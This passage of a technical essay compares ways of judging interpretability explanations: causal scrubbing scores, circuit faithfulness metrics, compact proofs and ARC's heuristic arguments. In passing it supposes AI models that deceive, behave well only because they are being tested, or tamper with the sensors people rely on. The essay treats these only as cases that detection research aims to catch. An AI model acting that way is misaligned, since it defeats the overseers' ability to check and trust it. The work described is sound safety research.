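Redwood Research concluded that the claims were reasonably but not completely accurate. By the other baseline, the constant guess, the full explanation is worse than no explanation. Judging by accuracy, this verdict seems too harsh, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right only 74% of the time. The scrubbed model often gets the answer right, but it is very confident when it is wrong, and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. One of the researchers later argued similarly that scrubbing keeps the network's confidence while removing some of its information. The researcher expected a simple recalibration of the outputs to beat the constant guess, but agreed that the original write-up should have included the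 comparison.

The scores fall as the experimenter adds claims because more specific hypotheses permit more swaps. Claim 3 lets the experimenter draw the third head's input at each position from a different string, and one apparent failure at any position makes that head signal "unbalanced". If each replacement had a 2% chance of causing a false alarm, 40 of them would cause at least one 55% of the time. A claim that is slightly wrong about a single position can therefore lower the score a lot when the experimenter tests it at every position.

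A score also doesn't show what an explanation is missing. An earlier version of claim 1 omitted the check for an opening parenthesis at the start and scored 88%. Adding the check raised the score to 93%, but the researchers noted that the 88% score would not have given them a reason to look for it. In another experiment, describing the third head's inputs in more detail raised the score from 77% to 84%, but the researchers thought the improvement was unjustified.

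### Induction in a two-layer model

The second experiment used a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and an induction head helps it predict "ley". On the standard account, a head in the first layer records at each word fragment the one before it. At the second "urs", the induction head attends to the fragment that followed the earlier "urs", which is "ley", and copies it.

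An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to decide where to look, and then copies information called the value. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests a separate claim about each. In the first hypothesis, the queries and values come directly from the word fragments, while the keys come only from the head that records the previous fragment. The later versions let in more information:

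| Version | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of every first-layer head on the current and previous fragments | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Extends queries and keys to the last three fragments | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
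| For queries, treats three of those heads as if they looked only at the current fragment | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds a rule for when the previous-fragment head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The team preferred the fifth version to the fourth even though its score was five points lower, because leaving four heads intact explains little about what they do. The score alone therefore can't rank explanations, and nobody has proposed a rule for how much accuracy to give up for more specificity. The rule in the last row raised the score even though the team knew it was partly wrong. It puts several kinds of unusual behaviour into one group, although the head behaves differently in each.

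In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36%, and the measured score is 35%. The method doesn't guarantee this, but if the pattern held more widely, an explanation made of 20 parts that each scored 97% would score only about 54% as a whole.

These percentages also use a different zero from the parenthesis scores. Here 0% is the loss when the induction heads receive another text, which is 0.213, and 100% is the original loss of 0.160. The standard account's 35% therefore corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. If 0% were instead the loss with shuffled labels, and that loss were 5, the same result would score over 99%. The narrower scale is better for studying induction because most of the model's performance doesn't depend on the induction heads. However, the different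 scales mean that 86% here can't be compared with 84% for the parentheses.

The score also depends on the choice of text. The team evaluated the model's predictions only after word fragments for which induction is often helpful. Including all fragments lowered the scores.

### Exact swaps and approximate verdicts

Redwood Research acknowledges an inconsistency that makes these scores harder to interpret. A swap requires an exact match on the stated feature, but the hypothesis as a whole can pass with an imperfect score.

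Suppose a network outputs a length between 0 and 100, all lengths are equally common, and one component holds the length. If the hypothesis is that the component holds the exact length, we can't replace 41.3 with 41.4, although this would cause almost no error. To permit the swap, we have to put both lengths in one group, for example by claiming that the component holds only the band from 40 to 50. We can then also replace 40.1 with 49.9. For bands of width w, the mean squared error after scrubbing is w²/6, and with shuffled labels it is 100²/6. This gives

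loss recovered = 1 − (w/100)²

The claim that the component distinguishes only bands of width 10 scores 99%. Even the claim that it distinguishes only the lower half of the range from the upper half scores 75%. A hypothesis that was exactly right on 99% of inputs and useless on the others would also score 99%, although it fails on a few inputs rather than being slightly off everywhere.

A language could avoid this confusion by letting the author write "within 1 unit" in the hypothesis itself. The final score would then measure how far the network falls outside the stated tolerance. In causal scrubbing, rounding, missing mechanisms and false claims all affect the same final score.

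### Shlegeris's reassessment

Some months after publication, Shlegeris wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He gave 20% and 50% as typical scores for the induction and parenthesis explanations, and he couldn't tell whether such scores meant that the explanations were basically wrong or mostly right but missing some minor factors. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. With the scores they had, he thought the explanations could plausibly be either good enough for AI safety work or too incomplete to be useful.

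His figures are lower than the published ones, which range from 35% to 91% for induction and from 72% to 93% for parentheses. He doesn't explain the difference. For induction, he may have had a stricter claim or a wider range of text in mind. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue by Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, one participant guesses that code for strict induction would recover 10–20% of an induction head's contribution, and another says that this fits the causal scrubbing results. For parentheses, the simplest hypothesis scores 48% relative to a constant guess. This is close to his 50%, but could be a coincidence.

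In a later review of the work, Shlegeris, speaking only for himself, still called the metric the most reasonable one by a large margin. He thought its main contribution was negative results, which led his team to abandon interpretability a few months later. He was glad they did, and wished they had never tried to produce faithful explanations. He believed nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model.

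At Redwood Research, Variengien got one of the disappointing results when he tested GPT-2's circuit for picking the right name. His first experiment left all the MLPs along the circuit's paths intact, because the original study hadn't examined them. Even a good score would not have shown what those MLPs contribute.

Shlegeris also suggested that few people had adopted the method because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, so researchers have little incentive to get it working. A commenter on Redwood Research's post agreed that poor scores had discouraged people, but objected that the method had been useful on small networks. The commenter had tested the explanation of the modular addition network with a hand-written version of causal scrubbing, and the explanation held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions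 to a pair of interpretability puzzles. These successes don't contradict Shlegeris's claim about larger networks, but they make it less likely that the method gives every explanation a low score.

### How close to 100% is close enough?

The 2023 dialogue shows why a high percentage might be inadequate. Suppose the loss is 10 for a crude baseline, 2.16 for a weak language model and 2 for a strong one. An explanation of the strong model that covered only what the weak one can do would score 98%, but it would leave out everything that makes the strong model better. One participant roughly estimated that explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would be like reducing it to GPT-3.5. If the dangerous abilities are the new ones, an explanation could score 90% without explaining any of them.

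Nanda found the argument compelling but doubted that explanations need to reach 99%. He thought the important differences between two such models lie in a few crucial places, so explaining those places might be enough. He also pointed out that ablation disturbs a network in ways unrelated to the explanation, for instance by changing the scale of its activations, so the test itself could cause some of the missing percentage. The reply was that the loss could just as well come from an explanation that is wrong in an important way. Both are possible, and we can't tell them apart from the score.

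They agreed more closely about one use, ruling out deception by listing every feature in a model. Nanda said this would probably require a score of something like 99.9%. His best example of a component explained across ordinary text was a head in GPT-2 that suppresses copying. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect, or 30–40% in a more specific version.

Nanda also asked about scoring an explanation by how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 it accounts for. The answer was that this only rescales the old score. With the invented losses above, moving the zero point from a loss of 10 to a loss of 2.16 changes a score of 98% to 0%. The new scale makes small gains at the top of the old one easier to see, but someone still has to decide how high a score is good enough.

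### Circuit scores depend on the test

Circuit scores have the same problem with baselines, and other problems too. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that seemingly minor changes in how an experimenter ablates the rest of the network can greatly change a circuit's score. The experimenter must choose the replacement values and whether to replace whole components or only the connections between them. Miller and colleagues concluded that published scores reflect these choices as well as the circuits, and that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

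For example, suppose a network's preference for the right name is g × s. The circuit computes s, which depends on the names. Another part of the network computes g, which is 1 whenever the sentence calls for a name, as every sentence in the dataset does. Resampling or averaging that part's activations leaves g at 1, so the circuit scores 100%. Zero ablation sets g to 0, so the circuit scores 0%. Resampling and averaging test whether the circuit can choose between names when g is 1. Zero ablation also tests whether the circuit can detect that a name is needed.

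How the results are averaged afterwards can matter as much. Suppose the full network's margins in favor of the right name are 1 on one sentence and 9 on another, and the circuit's are 2 and 6. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the network's gives 4/5, or 80%. Dividing the margins for each sentence and then averaging the two ratios gives 133%.

In 2025 Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes many of these choices so that researchers can compare methods on the same tasks and models. One part tests methods for finding circuits. It scores circuits of many sizes and summarises the results in two ways, by how well the circuits perform and by how closely they match the full model. A circuit that scores 120% does well on the first measure but loses points on the second. The other part tests methods for finding the variables of a high-level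 explanation inside a network's activations.

For circuits, the best methods estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections to keep. For variables, DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. DAS had an advantage because it trains on interchange interventions, which the benchmark also uses for scoring. The benchmark gives the field comparable scores, which it had lacked, but ranking first doesn't establish that a method's explanations are complete enough for any particular purpose.

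### Judging an explanation by its use

Shlegeris first responded to his doubts by proposing to keep the causal scrubbing score but stop treating it as the final measure of an explanation. Researchers would use the score to search for explanations, then judge a project by whether the explanations helped with a separate task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network or telling apart two mechanisms that it uses. He compared this to language models, which developers train to predict text but judge largely by the quality of what the models write. In his later review, he preferred to skip measures of faithfulness and judge any technique that uses a model's internals by its results. One task he suggested was measurement tampering detection, which is noticing when an AI has interfered with the sensors that people rely on.

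The 2023 dialogue includes a test of this kind. Researchers would take a task on which a large model does much better than a small one, derive an explanation from the large model, and add it to the small one. The explanation would succeed if the small model then closed 80% of the gap. Because the baseline is the small model's original performance, the explanation would get no credit for what that model could already do.

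Nanda has since moved in a similar direction. He had hoped that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer models, but in an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he described it as one useful tool among many for AI safety. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how his team at Google DeepMind replaced that ambition with proxy tasks that it can test on current models.

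A practical test gives an interpretable number, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation is true. Someone who mistook a detector of favourable reviews for a detector of film reviews could still use it to sort reviews successfully, as long as the films stayed popular. Another method might do the task better without explaining anything. That would be a good reason to use it, but it would not show whether the explanation is accurate. A practical test also needs cases with known answers. For a danger that nobody has observed in a real system, researchers have to construct artificial cases and hope that the real ones are similar.

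The parenthesis checker shows what this can miss. Any string that starts with a closing parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses also fails the running count, so in principle the check for an opening parenthesis at the start never changes the answer. An explanation that omits this check would predict the network's answers as well as one that includes it. Causal scrubbing revealed the omission because it tested the heads separately. The omission would matter to anyone who wanted to know which strings the network would still reject if the third head were disabled.

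## Proofs and heuristic arguments as other languages for explanations

A proof that a network is right on at least 95% of inputs has a plain meaning, unlike a loss-recovered score. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) used explanations of small networks to write such proofs. ARC funded the work but thinks large networks need something less strict than proof, and has proposed estimates that people can revise.

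### Turning an explanation into a proof

A compact proof establishes a lower bound on a network's accuracy over a precisely defined set of inputs. It consists of a program that computes the bound from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights, the program never returns a number above the true accuracy. The argument is short, so the length of the whole proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

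Anyone can write two proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy without understanding the network. The first runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. The second is a program that always returns 0, which takes almost no time but gives a true and useless bound. An explanation is valuable if it leads to a proof that takes much less time than the first and gives a much tighter bound than the second.

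The explanation guides the design of the program, but the proof doesn't assume that the explanation is true. For anything the explanation leaves out, the program has to use the values that would hurt the network most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. This resembles Shlegeris's idea of searching for the worst permitted swaps, but a proof has to cover the worst case, which a search can miss.

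### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLPs. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

They all worked in much the same way. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. Each time a number goes up by 1, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4. On (38, 5, 40, 12), the head would therefore give about 92% of its attention to 40 and 8% to 38. The order of the numbers and the path that bypasses the head hardly matter.

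The team wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging trick | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |
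| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |
| Quadratic treatment of attention | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

In the cubic proof, the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values, instead of the fourth power. Suppose the input is (10, 30, 50, 20). The network is right if its output for 50 is higher than its output for every other number. If we ignore the order of the input, the margin between 50 and any other number, multiplied by a positive factor, is a sum with one term for each number in the input. (The terms also depend on the last number, which is 20 throughout this example.) The sum for (10, 30, 50, 20) is therefore the average of the sums for (10, 10, 50, 20) and (30, 30, 50, 20). If the network is right on both of those, it is right on the original too. So the program needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers,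 assuming the worst order for each.

The sub-cubic proofs can't check every combination of three numbers, so they bound parts of the calculation separately, possibly using a different worst case for each. Suppose a margin is f + g, where f = y and g = z − y, with y either 0 or 10 and z either 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0, but minimising f and g separately gives −10, because f is lowest when y is 0 and g is lowest when y is 10. Moving the average of g over z, which is 0.5 − y, into f avoids this. The first part is then always 0.5, the remainder of g is at least −0.5, and the bound is 0. This trick raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

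Most of the reduction in proof length comes from the cubic proof, which uses only part of the explanation and is about four million times shorter than running the model on every input. The sub-cubic proofs require the whole explanation, but they are only about 16 times shorter than the cubic proof and lower the proven accuracy by another 25 points.

The last column counts how many numbers one would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, if the structure used in the proof is right. The proof that runs the network on every input leaves 64 outputs to measure for each of 64⁴ inputs. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers to measure, which Gross and colleagues take as evidence that compact proofs require understanding.

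They also looked at proofs that treat attention as varying along only one direction, the size of the number. The bound was tighter for networks where this was closer to the truth, even though the proofs were equally long. For the strategy with the clearest trend, how close it was accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. Tightness is therefore a rough measure of faithfulness.

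### Small errors without a pattern

The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each matrix with a simple approximation. The individual errors were small, and so was the actual error in the product. But the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, so its limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the resulting bound was useless. Multiplying out the matrices would have settled how the errors combine, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that computation.

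Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and 100 unexplained parts each add or subtract 0.01 from that lead. If the signs are independent and equally likely, these parts eliminate the lead on fewer than one input in a million. A proof that can't use independence must cover the case where all 100 parts subtract, which reduces the lead by 1, so it can't guarantee the right answer on any input.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't accumulate across layers. ARC sees this as a general problem with proofs, because proving that something has no structure is hard. For instance, mathematicians have found no pattern in the digits of π, but they can't prove that all ten digits are equally common.

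### Attempts to extend compact proofs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi gave compact proofs the highest ratings for explanatory virtues and describe them as a way to evaluate causal-mechanistic explanations produced by any method. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks trained on group operations. Its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier ones. This comparison is more informative than checking whether each explanation passes a test, because two explanations that both pass can still differ in what they let someone prove.

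*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied MLPs, which the first study had left out. It looked for explanations that bound an MLP's behaviour without running the MLP on every input, in time proportional to its number of parameters, which is the minimum for any proof that reads all the weights.

In these studies, people had to write a proof by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a general recipe based on crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that reconstruct the activations of many layers from one set of features. The proof follows the reconstruction error through the network:

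error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

K limits how much the layer can stretch a difference between two activations. If K is more than 1, the limit grows from layer to layer, like the rounding error in the earlier doubling example. The recipe gives useful bounds within a single MLP layer, but not for a full model.

Part of the new error arises when several features act on the same neuron. The paper turns this term into a penalty for training crosscoders, so that a single feature dominates each neuron. The researchers then deleted all but the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer of a 33-million-parameter language model. The crosscoder trained with the penalty kept 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. So the proof attempt was useful even without a good bound, because it showed what the explanation was missing.

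Other researchers prove less ambitious statements. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a mechanism observed on one input and proves facts about attention, such as which positions receive the most, that hold for all small changes to that input. These proofs don't bound accuracy over the whole range of inputs.

### Assuming independence until someone finds structure

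In a heuristic explanation, ARC's alternative, we assume there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and make a best estimate on that basis. If we treat the digits of π as random, we estimate that a tenth of them are zeros. If we treat the 100 signs in the earlier example as independent, we estimate that the errors almost never matter. Finding more structure can overturn the estimate. If someone showed that all 100 signs always agree, we would have to conclude that the network is wrong on half its inputs.

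ARC points out that interpretability researchers already reason heuristically. Suppose a neuron that detects curves feeds a later curve detector. Researchers take this connection as an explanation of the later neuron, although some other neuron could be cancelling the signal. A proof would have to rule that out, but researchers giving a heuristic explanation can ignore the possibility until someone finds such a neuron.

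ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the network that picks the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

### Surprise accounting

An estimate can be accurate by luck, so ARC also needs a measure of how good an explanation is. Surprise accounting adds two costs, both in bits:

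total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p), so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The first term counts the network features in the explanation that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we know those features. They play the same roles as a proof's length and the tightness of its bound, but we can add them because they share a unit.

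ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs. The top half combines the inputs through seven gates, each AND or OR, with NOT gates on some of the connections. The bottom half does the same with another seven gates, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" on all 256 inputs. ARC compares four explanations:

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
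|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, we would expect "true" half the time, so each of the 256 outputs adds 1 bit to the total. An OR gate with random inputs gives "true" three-quarters of the time, so with this explanation each output adds only log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Noticing that the gate is OR and not AND adds 1 bit.

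The pattern of NOT gates covers 15 pairs of connections and takes 15 bits to describe. At the inputs, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate, so the two halves start with opposite values. In later layers, either both connections in a pair have a NOT gate or neither does. If the AND and OR gates are random, each layer halves the correlation between the two halves, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125. This raises the probability of "true" from 0.75 to 0.78125, which saves only slightly more than the 15 bits needed to describe the pattern.

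The last pattern takes 7 bits to describe, one for each pair of gates. "Not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must therefore be true, and no surprise remains. This explanation is also a proof, but the method can also score explanations that are not proofs, such as the second and third.

Surprise accounting also addresses the problem of lookup tables. If a network has memorised 1,000 random yes-or-no facts, a table of them takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise, so it is no better than having no explanation, but no other explanation would do better. If the answers follow a rule that takes 20 bits to state, the rule is a far better explanation than the table.

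The score depends on which options one considers possible in advance. The final gate adds only 1 bit if AND and OR are the only options, but it would add 4 bits if all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely. When a commenter raised this, the example's author agreed that the choice of options is somewhat arbitrary and an obstacle to formalizing the method. ARC hadn't solved the problem at the time. The choice is much harder for a trained network than for a circuit of ANDs and ORs, so there is not yet an agreed way to compute a network's total surprise.

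### Facts that the weights can't explain

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt the plan. His main objection concerns empirical regularities. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president. No argument about the weights can recover that full reason, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to include the association as a brute fact.

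But once a language allows brute facts, someone has to decide which facts qualify. "The model behaves well whenever the prompt asks it to" is also a regularity. If researchers could accept it without further analysis, they would miss a model that behaves well only because it is being tested, which is the kind of case ARC most wants to detect.

ARC hoped to avoid a fixed boundary by using a measure of quality that gives higher scores for explaining the things that matter. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define such a measure. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but hasn't connected the two facts. An explanation that derives both from gravity would seem better than one that lists them separately. A search for the best explanation might then focus on physics that the model hasn't learned, and run out of time before it reached any deception.

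He raises related problems about things outside the network. If a model answers questions by running Python code, its accuracy partly depends on the Python interpreter. Explanations also often rely on someone's goals. For example, we expect food in a shop because competent employees want to stock the shelves. But "the AI wants the camera to show a diamond in the vault, and it is competent" would explain the camera's image equally well whether the AI was guarding the diamond or tampering with the camera.

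Matolcsi puts the chance that the ambitious plan works at about 0%, and reports that people at ARC usually say 10–20%. One ARC researcher, speaking personally, replied that the best case for the work rests on a more modest goal, a framework for heuristic arguments that people can convincingly apply to neural networks. Matolcsi answered that even this would have to deal with empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that Matolcsi was basically right, since any realistic model that poses a risk will have learned from real data. The only exception they had found was estimating the chance of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, which they didn't consider compelling. The researcher still thought empirical regularities would be easier to tackle once ARC had a working notion of heuristic explanation, but accepted that it was worth doing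 some work on both at once.

Another defender compared the search for explanations to training. A network learns to memorise "Barack Obama" and to compress facts about falling fruit without anyone telling it which to do, so a search with the right objective might make the same choices. The reply was that training makes these choices because they improve performance, whereas a search for explanations would also have to uncover scheming, even when explaining it doesn't help account for the model's performance.

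The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since developed a partial answer. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer argues that it is acceptable to learn about the world from samples because nobody has optimised the world to fool us. Training may have optimised the model to fool us, so we have to analyse the model from its weights.

For example, suppose a model computes x², and its inputs follow a normal distribution with a known variance of 1 and a mean of 1 that we don't know. We want to estimate the model's average output from 100 sample inputs. Averaging the 100 outputs has an expected squared error of 0.06. If we instead use the samples only to estimate the mean input, and then calculate the average output as mean² + 1, the error is about 0.04. This improvement depends on knowing the variance. If the variance were actually 2 and we still assumed it was 1, the true average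 output would be 3, but the second method would converge to 2 as we added samples.

This answer covers facts about the inputs, such as how often people ask for homework help. It doesn't determine which of the facts stored in the weights an explanation may take for granted, which leaves much of Matolcsi's objection unanswered. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on real data and doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

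### Trying to match random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete target. The usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour is to run it on random inputs. ARC conjectures that for every type of network, some method can do at least as well with the same amount of computation by reasoning from the weights and an explanation no larger than the network, up to a constant factor. An early version of the conjecture allowed the explanation to contain the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions.

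The method must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Informally, a mechanistic method never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. In Winer's example, a function gives 1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest, and we want its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰. If we check 1,000 numbers and get 520 ones, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic method might start from the assumption that the values are independent and average 0. The 1,000 results are then no evidence about other numbers, and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, which is almost 0. If the function were actually 1 everywhere, this estimate would stay near 0 until someone explained why the function is always 1.

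ARC accepts that drawback because sampling is a poor way to find rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing one such catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the main result so far, for MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. If a neuron receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, its total also has mean 0 and variance 1. If the neuron outputs this total when it is positive and 0 otherwise, we can calculate its average output, 0.399, without sampling. The method repeats such calculations layer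 by layer, tracking the means, the correlations between neurons and, for more accuracy, higher cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that this method takes less computation than sampling by a factor of the network's width, if the required error is small enough. In experiments with layers 256 neurons wide, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient for networks with four. For networks with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

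The method did particularly well on rare events. Using as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. That many samples would usually include no such event.

These networks have had no training, so they contain no learned structure to explain. The result supports the part of ARC's approach that estimates what happens when there is no structure, but it does not test the part that uses structure someone has found. Using Wu and colleagues' estimates to train a small network to imitate another was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees cover only random weights. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last layer is trained. ARC has also launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve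 the algorithms for random MLPs.

### How proofs and estimates compare with causal tests

Three false or incomplete explanations from earlier show how the languages differ. One leaves out the last number in the program that adds 2 too many, one treats two equal error terms as separate, and one mentions only h₁ and h₂ in the handmade XOR network. If we treat whatever each explanation omits as random, independent or as bad as possible, we get:

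| Explanation | True value | Causal scrubbing | Heuristic estimate | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the last number (average error) | 2 | 2 | 2 | at most 3 |
| Separates two equal errors (squared error) | 4 | 2 | 2 | at most 4 |
| Mentions one XOR pair of two (accuracy) | 100% | 75% | 75% | at least 50% |

The scrubbed values match the heuristic estimates because drawing activations from separate inputs makes them independent, as a heuristic explanation assumes. A heuristic explanation can therefore give the right number for the wrong reason, as causal scrubbing can. Surprise accounting penalizes an explanation for the details it includes, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake about the last number.

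A proof based on a false explanation gives a looser bound, but the bound still holds. The XOR case shows that omissions can also loosen the bound, even when they don't affect the results of other tests. Running h₁ and h₂ alone gives the right answer every time, but a proof that includes no information about h₃ and h₄ has to allow for them being active on (0, 0) and (1, 1), where they would make the answer wrong. However, all these proofs concern only outputs, so a valid bound doesn't show that the explanation behind it is true. Distinguishing quicksort from mergesort would require comparing how much each explanation shortened the proof.

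Because a proof allows for the worst case, its guarantee can become too weak to be useful when there are many error terms. The worst case happens to be the true one with two error terms, but with 100 independent ones, as in the earlier example, a proof guarantees nothing, while scrubbing and heuristic estimates both give nearly the right accuracy. If the noise has a pattern that nobody has noticed, however, only the proof remains reliable.

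Researchers have used causal tests on language models with billions of parameters, because the tests only require running a network and replacing its activations. Compact proofs, by contrast, have given good global bounds only for small networks on artificial tasks, and the best heuristic estimates are for random networks. Both methods also need a formal description of the inputs and of a right answer. Such a description is easy to write when the inputs are four numbers from 0 to 63, but nobody has one for the text that people send to a chatbot.
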